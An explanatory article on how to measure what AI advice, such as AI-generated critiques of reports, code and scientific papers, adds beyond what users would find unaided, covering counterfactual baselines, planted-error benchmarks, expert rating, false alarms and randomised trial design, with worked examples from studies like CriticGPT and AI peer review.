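# Measuring whether AI advice adds anything users would not have found unaided

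## What it means for advice to add something

People now ask AI systems to check reports, computer programs and plans for mistakes. How useful the resulting list of problems is depends partly on the user, who may have noticed some of them already. To measure what the advice contributed, researchers try to estimate its counterfactual uplift, which is what users achieve with the advice minus what the same users would have achieved without it.

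Suppose a reviewer at a charitable foundation reads a report on a school tutoring programme and writes down four flaws: the results leave out pupils who quit, one chart has a misleading axis, the summary overstates the findings, and the sample is small. She then gives the report to an AI assistant, which returns seven suggestions (a suggestion is one problem or piece of advice).

Three of the seven suggestions repeat points from her notes. These are confirming suggestions, meaning correct suggestions about problems the user had already noticed. A fourth is that the trial had no comparison group, although the report describes one. This is a false alarm, meaning a suggestion about a problem that does not exist. The other three are correct and new to her: the percentages in an appendix table do not add up, the reading test suits older children than those in the trial, and the statistical analysis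 ignores similarities between pupils in the same class.

Of the AI's six correct suggestions, three were new, but only two of those pointed out flaws the reviewer would have missed. She would have spotted the third flaw, the faulty percentages, herself, because they were in an appendix she had not yet opened and meant to read that afternoon. Her notes are enough to identify the confirming suggestions, but they don't show which of the new ones she would have reached later.

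*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) provides the same kind of tally for scientific peer review. In the study, 45 scientists rated individual criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. Some criticisms came from the journals' own reviewers (up to three per paper) and some from three AI models that have since been superseded. About 74% of the AI criticisms matched one that a human reviewer had made. The raters judged 81.8% of the other 26% correct, so roughly a fifth of the AI criticisms were both correct and absent from the human reviews. Raters put 57.6% of these in the top category of significance, somewhat below the 63.5% for correct AI criticisms that matched a human one.

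That fifth reflects only what a few people wrote down, so it is not an estimate of uplift, which depends on what they would have found on their own. A reviewer may notice a small flaw and leave it out of the review, or might have found it with another hour.

### Two outcomes, one of them always missing

Statisticians handle this kind of question with potential outcomes, a framework that Jerzy Neyman introduced in 1923 and Donald Rubin later extended. For each person and each real problem in the material, let Y1 equal 1 if the person would find the problem when given the advice, and 0 if not. Let Y0 be the corresponding value without the advice. The effect of the advice for that person and problem is Y1 − Y0, and there are four possible combinations of Y1 and Y0.

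| With advice (Y1) | Without advice (Y0) | Y1 − Y0 | In the reviewer's case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | The three confirmed flaws and the appendix percentages |
| 1 | 0 | +1 | The unsuitable reading test and the statistical error |
| 0 | 1 | −1 | The small sample, if she strikes it from her notes because the AI did not list it |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | Any flaw that she misses either way |

Her counterfactual uplift is the sum of Y1 − Y0 over all the real problems. It is 2 if she keeps her note about the sample and 1 if she deletes it. The confirming suggestions and the one she would have reached that afternoon are in the same row, because the count of added findings does not depend on whether a user has already found a problem or is about to.

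No one can observe how the same person does both with and without the advice. The reviewer reads the report either with the list or without it, and once she has seen the list she cannot unsee it. Letting her finish alone and then showing her the list does not fully solve this. It shows how she does with advice after a complete reading of her own, but she might have read quite differently with the list beside her from the start. Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, called the missing outcome the fundamental problem of causal inference. Researchers can still estimate the average effect by giving the advice to a random half of a group and comparing the halves, but this does not reveal the effect on each person.

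An average gain can also hide cases where AI made the decision worse. In *When is using AI the rational choice?*, Lehner and Yeo (2025) cross-tabulate the truth, the decision a person makes with AI, and the decision the same person would have made unaided. They illustrate this with invented figures for doctors who look for cancer in medical images. Scaled to 1,000 patients, of whom 200 have cancer, the doctors find 160 cancers with AI and would have found 145 without it. With AI, they find 25 cancers they would otherwise have missed, but miss 10 they would otherwise have found. Comparing only the two totals cannot distinguish this result from one where AI helps doctors find 15 more cancers and causes them to miss none.

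The table also covers the 800 healthy patients, among whom the AI prevents 90 false diagnoses and causes 70. A sum over real problems omits these patients, so a study of advice must separately count the false alarms that users come to believe.

### Unaided compared with what

Y0 is undefined until someone specifies the unaided baseline, which includes the time and other tools users have without the advice. Suppose a quick web search would have told the reviewer which ages the reading test suits, and a colleague trained in statistics would have caught the error in the analysis. The AI then added two findings compared with the reviewer working alone, one compared with the reviewer using a search engine, and none compared with the reviewer using both the search engine and the colleague's help. The time available also changes the count. If her comments had been due before lunch, she would never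 have reached the appendix, and the faulty percentages would have counted as a third added finding.

Researchers differ widely in what they give the comparison group. For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people who run experiments on how AI access changes human performance. Some of these experiments limit the comparison group to basic internet search or other non-AI tools, while others provide human experts or alternative software. One interviewee pointed out that a comparison group always has some technology, so the effect is "always relative to something". Programmers, for example, had editors that completed their code before they had the AI assistant Copilot.

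Search engines are no longer a simple baseline, because many now include AI answers in their results. One response, mentioned in *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological risk, is to restrict the comparison group to "2023 level online resources". Some companies have written a fixed year into their safety rules. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* uses unlimited access to the tools available in 2021 as the baseline for whether a model gives novices meaningful help towards a biological or chemical weapon. For AI research, it compares a model's effect with the researchers' "2024 baseline".

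A baseline from a fixed year keeps results comparable as models change, which is useful for a safety threshold. It is less useful to someone deciding whether to adopt a tool, who needs to know what users would otherwise do now. Many would use the AI they already have. *We need to get serious about uplift studies*, a post on the forum LessWrong, proposes comparing a person who has the current model with a person who has the next one, partly because people are increasingly unwilling to work without any AI. However, this comparison measures only what the next model adds to the current one.

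In peer review, the choice of baseline can greatly change how much an AI appears to add. Kim and colleagues found that one AI reviewer covered 27.1% of the criticisms that a given human reviewer made, and that a second human covered 25.8%. Human reviewers of the same paper mostly raise different points, so an editor who adds an AI to a single human reviewer will see many new criticisms, but would also have seen many by adding a second human. If a second human is the realistic alternative, that is the right baseline, and the AI's apparent contribution is much smaller.

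### Why a tool's own accuracy does not measure its added value

The usual way to test a tool is to run it alone on material with known problems and count how many it finds. That count can rank tools in the wrong order for a particular user. Suppose a document has ten real problems and a user working alone finds six. Tool X finds eight, including all six of hers, so it adds two. Tool Y finds only five, but three are ones she missed.

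| | Tool X | Tool Y |
|---|---|---|
| Problems the tool finds alone, of 10 | 8 | 5 |
| Problems the user had also found | 6 | 2 |
| Problems new to the user | 2 | 3 |
| Most that user and tool can find together | 8 | 9 |

X is much better than Y on its own, but Y can add more for this user. Of the four problems she misses, X catches two and Y catches three. Which tool adds more also depends on the user, since a beginner who finds nothing alone could gain eight findings from X and five from Y.

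Progress on a benchmark can be misleading in the same way. Suppose an earlier version of X caught only four of the six problems the user found herself, plus the same two she missed. Its score would have been six. The rise to eight in the newer version would look like a large improvement, but she would gain nothing from it.

These figures are ceilings. They assume that the user accepts every correct suggestion, rejects every false alarm and drops none of her own findings.

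### The value of information to an ideal user

Two formal measures generalise the example from lists of problems to decisions of any kind. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, start from a loss, a number that expresses how costly a wrong decision is. The value of a piece of information, v, is the amount by which it lowers the expected loss when someone uses it as well as possible, compared with the best decision anyone could make knowing nothing about the case. Write H for what the human knows and A for what the AI reports. The marginal value of the AI's information, given what the human knows, is then

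v(A|H) = v(A,H) − v(H)

that is, the value of having both minus the value of the human's knowledge alone. The tool's stand-alone value is v(A), and the two can be far apart. An AI that reads the same X-ray as an expert may be very useful to a layperson and have a v(A|H) near zero for the expert.

Advice can also be valuable without telling the user anything new. Amin and colleagues describe a disease that affects one person in a thousand, with a doctor and an AI who each detect 70% of cases and wrongly flag 1% of healthy people. A flag from either one puts the chance of disease at only 6.5%, which may be too low to justify treatment. If both flag the patient, and they relied on separate evidence, the chance is 83.1%. The AI's agreement can therefore change the decision even when the doctor already suspected the disease.

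How much advice adds depends largely on how far the AI's evidence overlaps with the human's. In a simplified model, Amin and colleagues define an overlap coefficient as the share of the AI's evidence that the human already has. For someone who uses the information perfectly, v(A|H) rises with the AI's strength and falls as the overlap grows. If we count problems instead of pieces of evidence, the overlap is 6/8 for tool X and 2/5 for tool Y, so tool Y can add more even though it is weaker.

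A person's decisions are easier to record than their knowledge, and Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025) base their measure on decisions in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-Making*. Their agent-complementary information value is the best expected payoff from using someone's decisions together with a new signal, minus the best expected payoff from using the decisions alone. To estimate it, a researcher needs past cases with the human's decision, the AI's output and the truth. The researcher fits one statistical model that predicts the truth from the human decisions and another that also uses the AI's output, picks the best action under each, and averages the difference in payoff. Anything the human saw but didn't act on therefore counts as information the human lacked. In the reviewer's case, a flaw she noticed but left out of her comments would look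 the same as one she never saw.

Both measures apply to an ideal user who knows exactly how reliable each source is and how much the two overlap. Amin and colleagues show that, for common loss functions such as squared error, the real gain equals v(A|H) minus a penalty for imperfect use. The penalty can exceed v(A|H), in which case the advice makes decisions worse. For example, a doctor who has read the same scan as an AI will be too confident if they treat its agreement as independent support.

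An experiment by Guo and colleagues suggests that the ideal may only loosely predict what people do. In it, 421 participants estimated house prices, first alone and then with one of two AI models. The models were about equally accurate, with average errors of 14.30% and 14.51%, but the first used two features of the houses that the researchers had disguised so that participants could not interpret them. By the researchers' measure, its complementary information amounted to 4.61 percentage points of error, against 2.00 for the second model. Participants who used the first model cut their error by 6.24 points, and those who used the second by 5.96. The difference is in the predicted direction, but it is small and the uncertainty ranges overlap.

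Both gains are also larger than the supposed ideal values because the two calculations use different baselines. The measure starts from the best use anyone could make of the participants' guesses, while the experiment started from the guesses as they stood. In the experiment, an AI could therefore also help by correcting errors that a good statistician could have removed without it. Neither formal measure can replace observing what users do with the advice.

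### The word "uplift"

Researchers do not agree on what "uplift" means. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) collects conflicting uses. The research organisation RAND has used the word for any increase in human performance from AI access, while the UK's AI Safety Institute has used it for the help AI gives people who intend harm. OpenAI has sometimes used it for changes between versions of a model, with no human involved. In marketing, "uplift modelling" means predicting which individuals will respond to a treatment such as an advertisement.

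Studies also report gains in different ways. In a table of studies on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists some results as differences between group averages and others as ratios, such as 2.53 times for one model. The two measures can give very different impressions. Going from six findings to eight and going from one to three are both gains of two, but the ratios are 1.33 and 3.

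Another complaint is that the word "uplift" implies improvement. Paskov and colleagues call "human uplift study" a misnomer because some of these studies find no increase in performance, and *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* prefers the neutral "treatment effect". Counterfactual uplift, defined as Y1 − Y0, is however zero when the advice changes nothing and negative when users would have done better without it.

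## Deciding which problems are real and how much they matter

The foundation reviewer's AI assistant wrongly reported that the tutoring trial had no comparison group. If she believes this and adds it to her comments, a researcher who only counts comments will conclude that the advice helped. A study therefore needs a way to decide which problems are real before it compares results.

Users' reactions to suggestions are a poor standard for deciding which problems are real. Nguyen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, looked at 283 comments that users of a public AI paper reviewer had voted down. An AI judge, whose labels the researchers checked on a sample, attributed 109 of these votes to false alarms and 63 to the author dismissing a correct point. Users also clicked "resolved" on 41% of the comments they voted down, compared with 24% of those they voted up,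 probably because some used the button to get rid of a comment.

Researchers mostly rely on three other standards: problems planted in the material, problems that other people found earlier, and the judgments of experts who don't know who made each suggestion. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024), an OpenAI study, combined all three to test CriticGPT, a model from the GPT-4 family trained to point out mistakes in code written by ChatGPT. AI has long since surpassed CriticGPT, but the study is still a good guide to how each standard affects the results.

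### Planted problems

McAleese and colleagues paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into programs written by ChatGPT and describe each bug as if they had caught it in a code review. The contractors also had to check that an AI critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts, though OpenAI did not strictly enforce this rule. Researchers can plant errors in prose too, as OpenAI did in a 2022 study with deliberately misleading summaries.

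Planting problems lets researchers count the ones that everyone misses, because they know what there is to find. It also makes scoring more consistent. Contractors in the CriticGPT study agreed more often on whether a review mentioned a bug already described to them than on whether the review was comprehensive or contained trivial complaints.

For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted ten errors in each of ten psychology papers. His first set was too easy for the AI models, so he made subtler ones, partly by deleting information that a careful reader would ask for. The best system, GPT-5.5 with high reasoning effort, caught 71 of the 100 errors. The worst, a commercial tool called Reviewer3, caught 30. Together the systems caught 93, and the seven they all missed were deletions. In one case, Litvak had removed the authors' preregistration details and their statement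 that they had reported all measures and exclusions.

The study did not measure false alarms. GPT-5.5 made 512 comments in the run that caught 71 errors, and nobody knows how many of the other comments were correct, because the papers already had flaws before the researchers planted any. This is a general weakness of planted problems, since a person who finds a real flaw that the researchers did not plant gets no credit for it and may even appear to have raised a false alarm.

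A planted error can also turn out not to be an error. Nguyen and colleagues used an AI model to plant errors in papers from eight fields, then checked 40 of the errors by hand. They judged 33 to be valid, two not to be errors and five ambiguous. Someone who rightly ignores a planted change that isn't an error loses a point. Litvak did not check all 100 of his planted errors by hand.

Researchers choose the mix of errors, and that mix largely determines the score. In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) had an AI model check short financial briefs, some of which contained one wrong figure. When the model checked at least part of a brief, it caught 89% of the wrong figures that belonged to another company, which left a visible duplicate in the brief, but only 44–67% of each other kind of error. Nguyen and colleagues warn that errors invented by an AI model may be the kind that AI reviewers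 notice, so scores could overstate how well these reviewers find the errors that matter to experts.

A study of added value depends most on how hard the planted problems are for people to find. No tool can add much if unassisted users find nearly all of them, while nearly any competent tool will look valuable if those users find almost none. Researchers can gauge the difficulty by first testing a few people without AI, and they should report how often those people found each problem.

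### Problems that other people found earlier

McAleese and colleagues also tested CriticGPT on naturally occurring mistakes, taken from ordinary ChatGPT answers that a human rater had scored low while pointing out a clear fault. The deliberately inserted bugs were more severe on average and harder for people to catch, but they were unlike the mistakes ChatGPT makes by itself. The naturally occurring bugs were easier, as one would expect, since a person had already caught them.

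The choice between inserted and naturally occurring bugs could change which model looked better. CriticGPT had trained mostly on inserted bugs, and it learned to leave out kinds of error that were rare among them. Its basic version missed far fewer inserted bugs than ChatGPT did, but its reviews could be less comprehensive than ChatGPT's when the bugs were naturally occurring.

Problems from past reviews are easy to collect, and they are real enough that someone bothered to report them. But they have a serious bias for measuring what advice adds, because they include only problems that a person noticed. They leave out the problems people tend to miss, where advice could add the most.

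OpenAI's training data contained many problems that the original raters had missed. McAleese and colleagues ran CriticGPT on answers that one contractor had rated "flawless". When it flagged a problem, they asked a person to review the answer with the critique in hand. In 24% of these cases, the reviewer concluded that the critique had identified a problem that substantially lowered the answer's rating. When a second contractor rated "flawless" answers without a critique, only 6% received similarly poor ratings. The difference between the two figures doesn't measure uplift, because the 24% covers only answers that CriticGPT had flagged. But a list based on the first contractor's ratings would have contained none of the problems that the reviewers confirmed.

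This standard can also penalise a tool for making correct criticisms that human reviewers did not make. Kim and colleagues built a benchmark that scores an AI reviewer partly by how many of the human reviewers' best criticisms it repeats. The best of twelve models repeated 39.0%. GPT-5.4 repeated only 26.6%, although an AI judge rated 93.8% of GPT-5.4's criticisms correct, significant and well supported. Human reviewers also overlap little with each other, so a low score on this measure is weak evidence of a bad review.

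### Expert judgement with the source hidden

Experts can judge suggestions about unaltered material, including suggestions about problems no one had found before. They need to judge them without knowing the source, because people are biased about their own work and about AI. When McAleese and colleagues collected training data, contractors rated their own bug descriptions alongside AI critiques, and typically scored their own higher than independent raters did. In the evaluation, contractors compared four reviews of the same program without knowing who or what had written them, and never rated their own.

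They gave each review separate scores from 1 to 7 for several questions:

- Did it point out the known bug?
- Was it comprehensive, meaning that it missed no clear and severe problem?
- Did it contain an invented bug?
- Did it contain a nitpick?
- How good was it overall?

The separate scores are useful because reviews can be good and bad in different ways. One review might report a real, serious bug and another that doesn't exist, while a second review makes two correct but trivial points. An overall score alone would not show why a rater preferred one of them.

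The study used these scores to compare people alone, CriticGPT alone, and people assisted by CriticGPT. The people were contractors with a median of five years' Python experience, who spent about 50 minutes on each review and could run the code. Those with assistance started from a form that already contained CriticGPT's comments. They often deleted some of these comments and less often added their own.

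On naturally occurring bugs, people assisted by the critic wrote reviews that were much more comprehensive than those of people working alone and about as comprehensive as the critic's. Their reviews had fewer invented bugs and nitpicks than the critic's, but more than those of unassisted people. These differences are mostly not visible in raters' overall preferences. Raters preferred the critic's review to an unassisted person's in 62.8% of comparisons, and preferred an assisted person's review to an unassisted person's in 60.4%.

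Better reviews did not always lead to better decisions. In a separate experiment, contractors had 20 minutes to decide which of two solutions to a difficult programming problem was correct. Automated tests had already shown which one was. Critiques from an early version of the critic did not significantly improve the contractors' choices.

Kim and colleagues collected expert ratings on a much larger scale. The scientists spent 469 hours judging 2,960 criticisms. They first decided whether a criticism was correct. If it was, they rated its significance, and if it was at least marginally significant, they judged whether the evidence supported it. The study did not hide which criticisms came from AI. The rating sheet referred to "AI Reviewer 1", and the AI criticisms had a distinctive layout of claims and quotations, so the scientists' opinions of AI could have raised or lowered their ratings.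 To hide the source properly, the researchers would have had to rewrite all the criticisms in one format.

Experts also disagree with each other. Two scientists independently rated 908 of the criticisms and agreed on whether they were correct 85.8% of the time. But the scientists called roughly 88% of all criticisms correct, and two people assigning labels at random at that rate would agree nearly 80% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was only 0.28. Kim and colleagues prefer Gwet's AC1, which works better when one answer dominates and which was 0.82. The scientists agreed on which of three levels of significance to assign just 59.9% of the time.

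Whether something is a problem can depend on the norms of a field. One AI review criticized a particle physics paper for omitting details that outsiders would need to reproduce its analysis. The expert rating this criticism agreed that the details were missing but called it irrelevant, because the CERN laboratory keeps them internally and does not expect authors to publish them. A rater from another field might well have marked the same criticism as a valuable finding.

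Experts rate only what someone has suggested, so a problem that everyone overlooks never enters the data. Planted problems fill this large gap in expert judgement, and experts can judge the comments that match no planted problem. A study that has the resources for both methods should use both.

Neither Litvak's benchmark nor the ratings by Kim and colleagues show what a user would have missed. No person reviewed Litvak's altered papers, so a psychologist working alone might have caught most of the 71 errors that GPT-5.5 caught, or very few. Kim and colleagues had human reviews, but these came from the journal's reviewers, not from the author or editor who might receive the AI's advice, and nobody in the study used that advice. They also kept only the first three human reviews of each paper, so a point that only a fourth reviewer made would count as one no human had raised.

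### Merging duplicates and matching findings

A study should count each flaw once, even if a tool reports it several times, such as a miscalculated average that appears in the abstract, the results and the conclusion. Researchers who pool several tools should also merge duplicates across them. In Kim and colleagues' data, a criticism from one AI reviewer matched a criticism from another in 20.9% of pairs, compared with 3.4% for two human reviewers, so adding up the AI reviewers' lists would count many flaws two or three times.

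Researchers then need a rule for deciding when two differently worded findings describe the same problem. Nguyen and colleagues first checked that the passage quoted in a comment contained approximately the text they had altered. An AI judge then rated from 1 to 5 whether the explanation described the planted error, and a rating of 3 or more counted as a match. Because of this second step, a comment that quotes the right sentence for the wrong reason gets no credit. The first step is harder to apply when the error is a deletion, which leaves no altered text to quote, or when a reviewer quotes the other half of a contradiction.

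Kim and colleagues counted two criticisms as the same if they had the same target and made the same complaint about it. For example, noting that a chart lacks error bars and disliking its colours count as different criticisms, even though both are about the chart. The table gives the share of one human reviewer's criticisms that other reviewers also raised, under a looser rule and under this one.

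| Who else reviewed the paper | Same target | Same target and same criticism |
|---|---|---|
| One other human | 43.8% | 25.8% |
| One AI reviewer | 64.2% | 27.1% |
| Three AI reviewers together | 83.0% | 46.3% |

With the loose rule, an AI reviewer appears to cover far more of a human's concerns than a second human does, but the difference almost disappears with the strict rule. In a study of added value, a loose rule would also misclassify many new suggestions as confirming ones, because a user who had noted anything about the chart would seem to have found the missing error bars.

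Large studies usually leave the matching to an AI judge, and small error rates can then matter a great deal. Kim and colleagues had 65,704 pairs of criticisms to compare. On 164 pairs that people had labelled, their judge recognised 87.1% of true matches (its sensitivity) and correctly rejected 96.8% of non-matches (its specificity). But if only 3.4% of pairs truly match, such a judge will report matches in about 6% of them, and half of those will be wrong. The researchers therefore applied the Rogan–Gladen correction:

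true share = (reported share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

This corrects the overall percentage but does not show which matches are wrong. When a study depends on whether a particular user had already found a particular problem, people should check the matches that decide it. The checkers should not know which group a list came from. Rewording the findings first helps conceal this, since assisted users may copy the AI's phrasing.

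### Severity and false alarms

Counting findings gives a typing error the same weight as a flaw that overturns the conclusion. Scoring them by severity can reverse a result. In the study by Kim and colleagues, GPT-5.2's criticisms were correct less often than those of the human reviewer whom the scientists rated best on each paper (86.2% against 92.3%). But 60.0% of GPT-5.2's criticisms were correct, highly significant and well supported, compared with 48.2% of the top-rated reviewers'.

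Researchers do not always mean the same thing by severity. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) planted 357 errors in 30 papers on astrophysics and machine learning, and rated each as subtle, clear or blatant. The subtle numerical errors included a slip in the second decimal place, and the blatant ones included percentages that added up to more than 100. These ratings mainly describe how conspicuous an error is, not how much harm it would do. A misplaced decimal point in a drug dose is easy to overlook and can be fatal. Giving extra weight to blatant errors would also reward a tool for finding errors its user would probably have noticed anyway.

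If researchers score findings by severity, the points they assign to each level can decide which tool wins. Suppose one tool adds a serious finding and a minor one, and another adds four minor ones. If a serious finding is worth five points and a minor one is worth one, the first tool wins six to four, but it loses four to three if a serious finding is worth only two. Researchers should fix the weights before seeing any results, and publish the unweighted counts as well.

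False alarms need a separate score because a tool can catch more problems by reporting more. McAleese and colleagues found that longer reviews were more likely to include the known bug, but also more likely to include nitpicks and invented bugs. Zubeldia and colleagues measured false alarms by running each AI reviewer on copies of the papers without planted errors. These copies could still contain other errors, so a panel of AI models and automated calculations checked each complaint. For most systems, fewer than 10% of complaints were clearly false. Complaints about mathematics were much less reliable. Across the leading systems, 30% of them were false in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning.

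The false-alarm rate can rise even when users have fewer false alarms to deal with. With a short prompt, GPT-5.5 flagged 131 problems in the machine learning papers, of which 12 were false alarms. With longer instructions, it flagged 69, of which nine were false alarms. The rate rose from 9% to 13%, but a user would have had three fewer false alarms to check. Studies should therefore report the number of false alarms per document, how long users spent checking them, and how many they believed.

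### The break-even defect cost

Advice may save time but let more errors through, or take time but prevent errors. To judge whether the tradeoff is worthwhile, someone has to assign a cost to an error, and that cost depends on the work. Lijo proposes reporting the cost at which the decision would change, which he calls the break-even defect cost.

To calculate it, researchers time people with and without the tool until they hand over the finished work. Independent auditors then check the work from both groups without knowing which had AI, and record whether each piece contains a defect. The formula is

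break-even defect cost = minutes saved per task / extra defects per task

In Lijo's example, a tool saves 18 minutes per task but lets through three extra defects per 100 tasks, so it saves 18 / 0.03 = 600 minutes per extra defect. The tool is worth using if a defect takes less than ten hours to deal with later. A company that can fix a mistake in an hour and one that would have to recall a product can therefore reach opposite decisions from the same result.

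Lijo applied the formula to an earlier experiment in which business consultants worked on a task chosen to be difficult for GPT-4. Without AI, they took 37.7 minutes on average and 84.5% of them got the right answer. Those who had GPT-4 and a short introduction to prompting took 26.2 minutes, but only 60.0% were right. They saved 11.5 minutes on average but gave 24.5 more wrong answers per 100, which put the break-even point at about 47 minutes. Using the AI made sense only if someone could later catch and correct a wrong answer in less time than that.

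Advice on finished work will often add time, because users have to read and check the suggestions. Suppose it adds 12 minutes per report and prevents four defective reports in every 100. That is 12 / 0.04 = 300 minutes for each defective report prevented, so the advice is worth having if preventing one is worth more than five hours of work.

The calculation already includes the time users waste on false alarms. It includes the damage from believing a false alarm only if the auditors also look for correct work that users changed. Because the formula uses a single average cost for all defects, a tool that prevents many small errors but causes a few disastrous ones can look better than it is. If the auditors miss the same share of defects in both groups, the difference between the groups will look smaller than it is. If they are better at spotting the kind of error that one group tends to make,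 they can find a difference where none exists.

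## Comparing people with and without the advice

Suppose the foundation gave its AI assistant to every reviewer who asked for it and then compared their reports with everyone else's. The reviewers who asked might be more careful than the others, or weaker at statistics, and either difference could be mistaken for an effect of the advice. Choosing at random who gets the advice avoids this problem.

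### Assigning people and documents

In the simplest design, researchers randomly assign each person to one of two groups and give everyone the same documents. With 20 people in each group, most of the best readers could end up in one group by chance. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* therefore recommends measuring people's expertise and experience with AI beforehand and randomising separately within each level. If 12 of the 40 people are statisticians, six go into each group. Experience with AI can matter a lot. One researcher interviewed by Paskov and colleagues expected generative AI to give little uplift to someone who had never used it, but thought the same person might do well with it after six months of practice.

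Alternatively, each person can work in both conditions, reviewing some documents with the advice and others without it. This is a crossover design. It needs fewer people, because a reviewer's skill helps both conditions equally. Nobody should see the same document twice, so researchers split the documents at random into two sets. They also vary the order, since people get tired or improve with practice. Four randomly chosen groups cover every combination:

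| Group | First session | Second session |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Set A without advice | Set B with advice |
| 2 | Set A with advice | Set B without advice |
| 3 | Set B without advice | Set A with advice |
| 4 | Set B with advice | Set A without advice |

The main weakness of a crossover is that people learn from advice. A reviewer who has just seen the AI point out an unsuitable reading test may check for one in the next report, which she reviews alone. Her unaided result improves, so the advice appears to add less. Varying the order does not remove this bias, because only groups 2 and 4 can carry lessons into their unaided session. Researchers can avoid the bias by comparing only the first sessions, but they then lose half the data and the advantage of comparing people with themselves. If the advice is likely to teach people something, using different people in each condition is safer.

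An organisation with only three reviewers can randomise reports instead of reviewers, so that chance decides whether each incoming report gets AI advice. The result then applies only to those three people. If colleagues discuss their work, or people in the unaided group might use AI anyway, researchers may have to randomise whole teams or offices.

A cheaper option is to omit the unaided group. *We need to get serious about uplift studies* suggests timing engineers on 50 tasks with the latest AI and comparing the results with estimates of how long the tasks would take without it. The post puts the cost at roughly $10,000 for each new model, assuming about an hour per task. However, this method can't distinguish errors in the estimates from effects of the AI.

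### Keeping the conditions equal

Both groups should have the same total time, including the time the assisted group spends reading and checking suggestions. If people can stop whenever they like, one group may find more simply because it worked longer.

Pay should follow the same rule in both groups, but the choice of rule still matters. A flat fee tempts assisted users to accept the AI's list and leave. A bonus for every reported problem encourages false alarms. A bonus for each real problem, with a deduction for each false alarm, rewards something closer to what the study is trying to measure. *STREAM (ChemBio)* warns that incentives can dramatically affect participants' performance.

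The AI must also stay the same throughout the experiment. One of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees was still designing an experiment when they noticed that a model had started refusing more requests after an update, and the team could no longer get the earlier version. A study of advice on fixed documents can avoid this problem by generating and saving all the suggestions in advance.

Researchers should log which suggestions each person saw, accepted, edited and rejected, and when. The main analysis should still compare everyone in the two groups, including people who ignored the advice. Suppose 30% of the assisted group never open the list of suggestions. They may be the least careful reviewers, so dropping them could make the advice look better than it is. If the assisted group finds 0.7 more problems per person on average, that is the effect of offering the advice. Dividing 0.7 by the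 70% who opened the list gives an average effect of 1 more problem for each of those people, provided that the offer made no difference to the others.

Researchers should choose one main outcome, such as the number of planted problems a person finds in 40 minutes, and register it publicly before they collect any data. If they test 20 outcomes at the usual 5% level, on average one will appear "significant" even if the advice does nothing.

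### OpenAI's 2022 critique experiment

*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) is an early example of this kind of study. The OpenAI experiment tested whether critiques written by a language model, primitive by today's standards, helped people find flaws in summaries. Contractors, whom the paper calls labellers, received a passage from a story, encyclopedia entry or web article, along with a summary of what it said on some topic. They had to write as many different critiques of the summary as they could.

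Each topic had three summaries. The model wrote one, a person wrote an honest one, and the same person wrote a misleading one with a flaw meant to be hard to detect. Labellers reviewed each summary with and without assistance, which made six conditions, each with a different labeller. None of the labellers had seen the passage before. The paper does not report whether they were assigned to conditions at random.

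Assisted labellers saw up to eight distinct critiques from the model, in order of how helpful the model predicted they would be. They could click on a critique to use it and then edit the text. OpenAI paid the labellers by the hour and set no time limit.

Assisted labellers found about 50% more critiques. The increase was largest for minor flaws, but they also found more major and critical ones. When the model had written the summary, assisted labellers found something to criticise in 78% of cases, compared with 54% for unassisted labellers, and gave an average rating of 4.9 out of 7, compared with 5.6.

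People who see a list of complaints might accept bad ones, so Saunders and colleagues used the misleading summaries as a check. The writer of each summary had recorded its intended flaw, usually just one. The researchers later checked whether the labellers had found that flaw, and judged whether their other critiques were valid.

| Misleading summaries | Without assistance | With assistance | Difference (95% interval) |
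|---|---|---|---|
| Intended flaw found | 27 ± 5% | 45 ± 5% | 18 points (4 to 32) |
| Valid critiques per summary | 0.62 ± 0.07 | 0.96 ± 0.09 | 0.34 (0.12 to 0.56) |
| Valid and novel critiques per summary | 0.18 ± 0.05 | 0.24 ± 0.06 | 0.06 (−0.09 to 0.21) |

The paper's error bars show one standard error on each side, about half the width of a 95% interval. The last column combines these standard errors. The standard error of a difference between two independent figures is the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors. For the intended flaw, that is √(5² + 5²), or about 7 points, so the 95% interval extends 1.96 times that on each side of 18. This interval is probably a little too wide, because the same summaries appeared in both conditions and the two figures are therefore not fully independent.

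The experiment gives good evidence that assistance helped people find the intended flaws, but the size of the benefit is very uncertain. If assistance had no effect, a difference of at least 18 points would occur about 1% of the time (p ≈ 0.011). The corresponding probability for valid critiques is about 0.3%. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* proposes a threshold of 0.5% for new claims about AI's effects, and only the result for valid critiques meets it.

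The result for novel critiques, meaning valid ones the author had not intended, is much weaker (p ≈ 0.44). It is compatible with anything from a small loss to more than a doubling, so the study provides very little evidence about whether the AI helped people find flaws that nobody had planted in these summaries.

There are probably fewer separate flaws than valid critiques. Adding intended flaws and novel critiques gives 0.45 + 0.24 = 0.69 per assisted summary, well below the 0.96 valid critiques, so labellers may have made some points more than once. In one randomly chosen example from the paper, the model repeated itself, using three of its five critiques to correct "principals" to "principles", and a person marked all three as helpful.

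Assisted labellers also wrote more invalid critiques, mainly because they wrote more critiques overall. The researchers judged 71% of critiques valid with assistance and 73% without. Given the number of critiques written, these shares imply about 0.39 invalid critiques per summary with assistance, compared with 0.23 without.

Paul Christiano, who used to work with the OpenAI team, reviewed the study in an AI Alignment Forum post, *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws*. He called it a "promising sign of life" but not yet a convincing demonstration that the approach would work in practice. He thought its test with misleading summaries was the cleanest, and found how it controlled for time unsatisfying.

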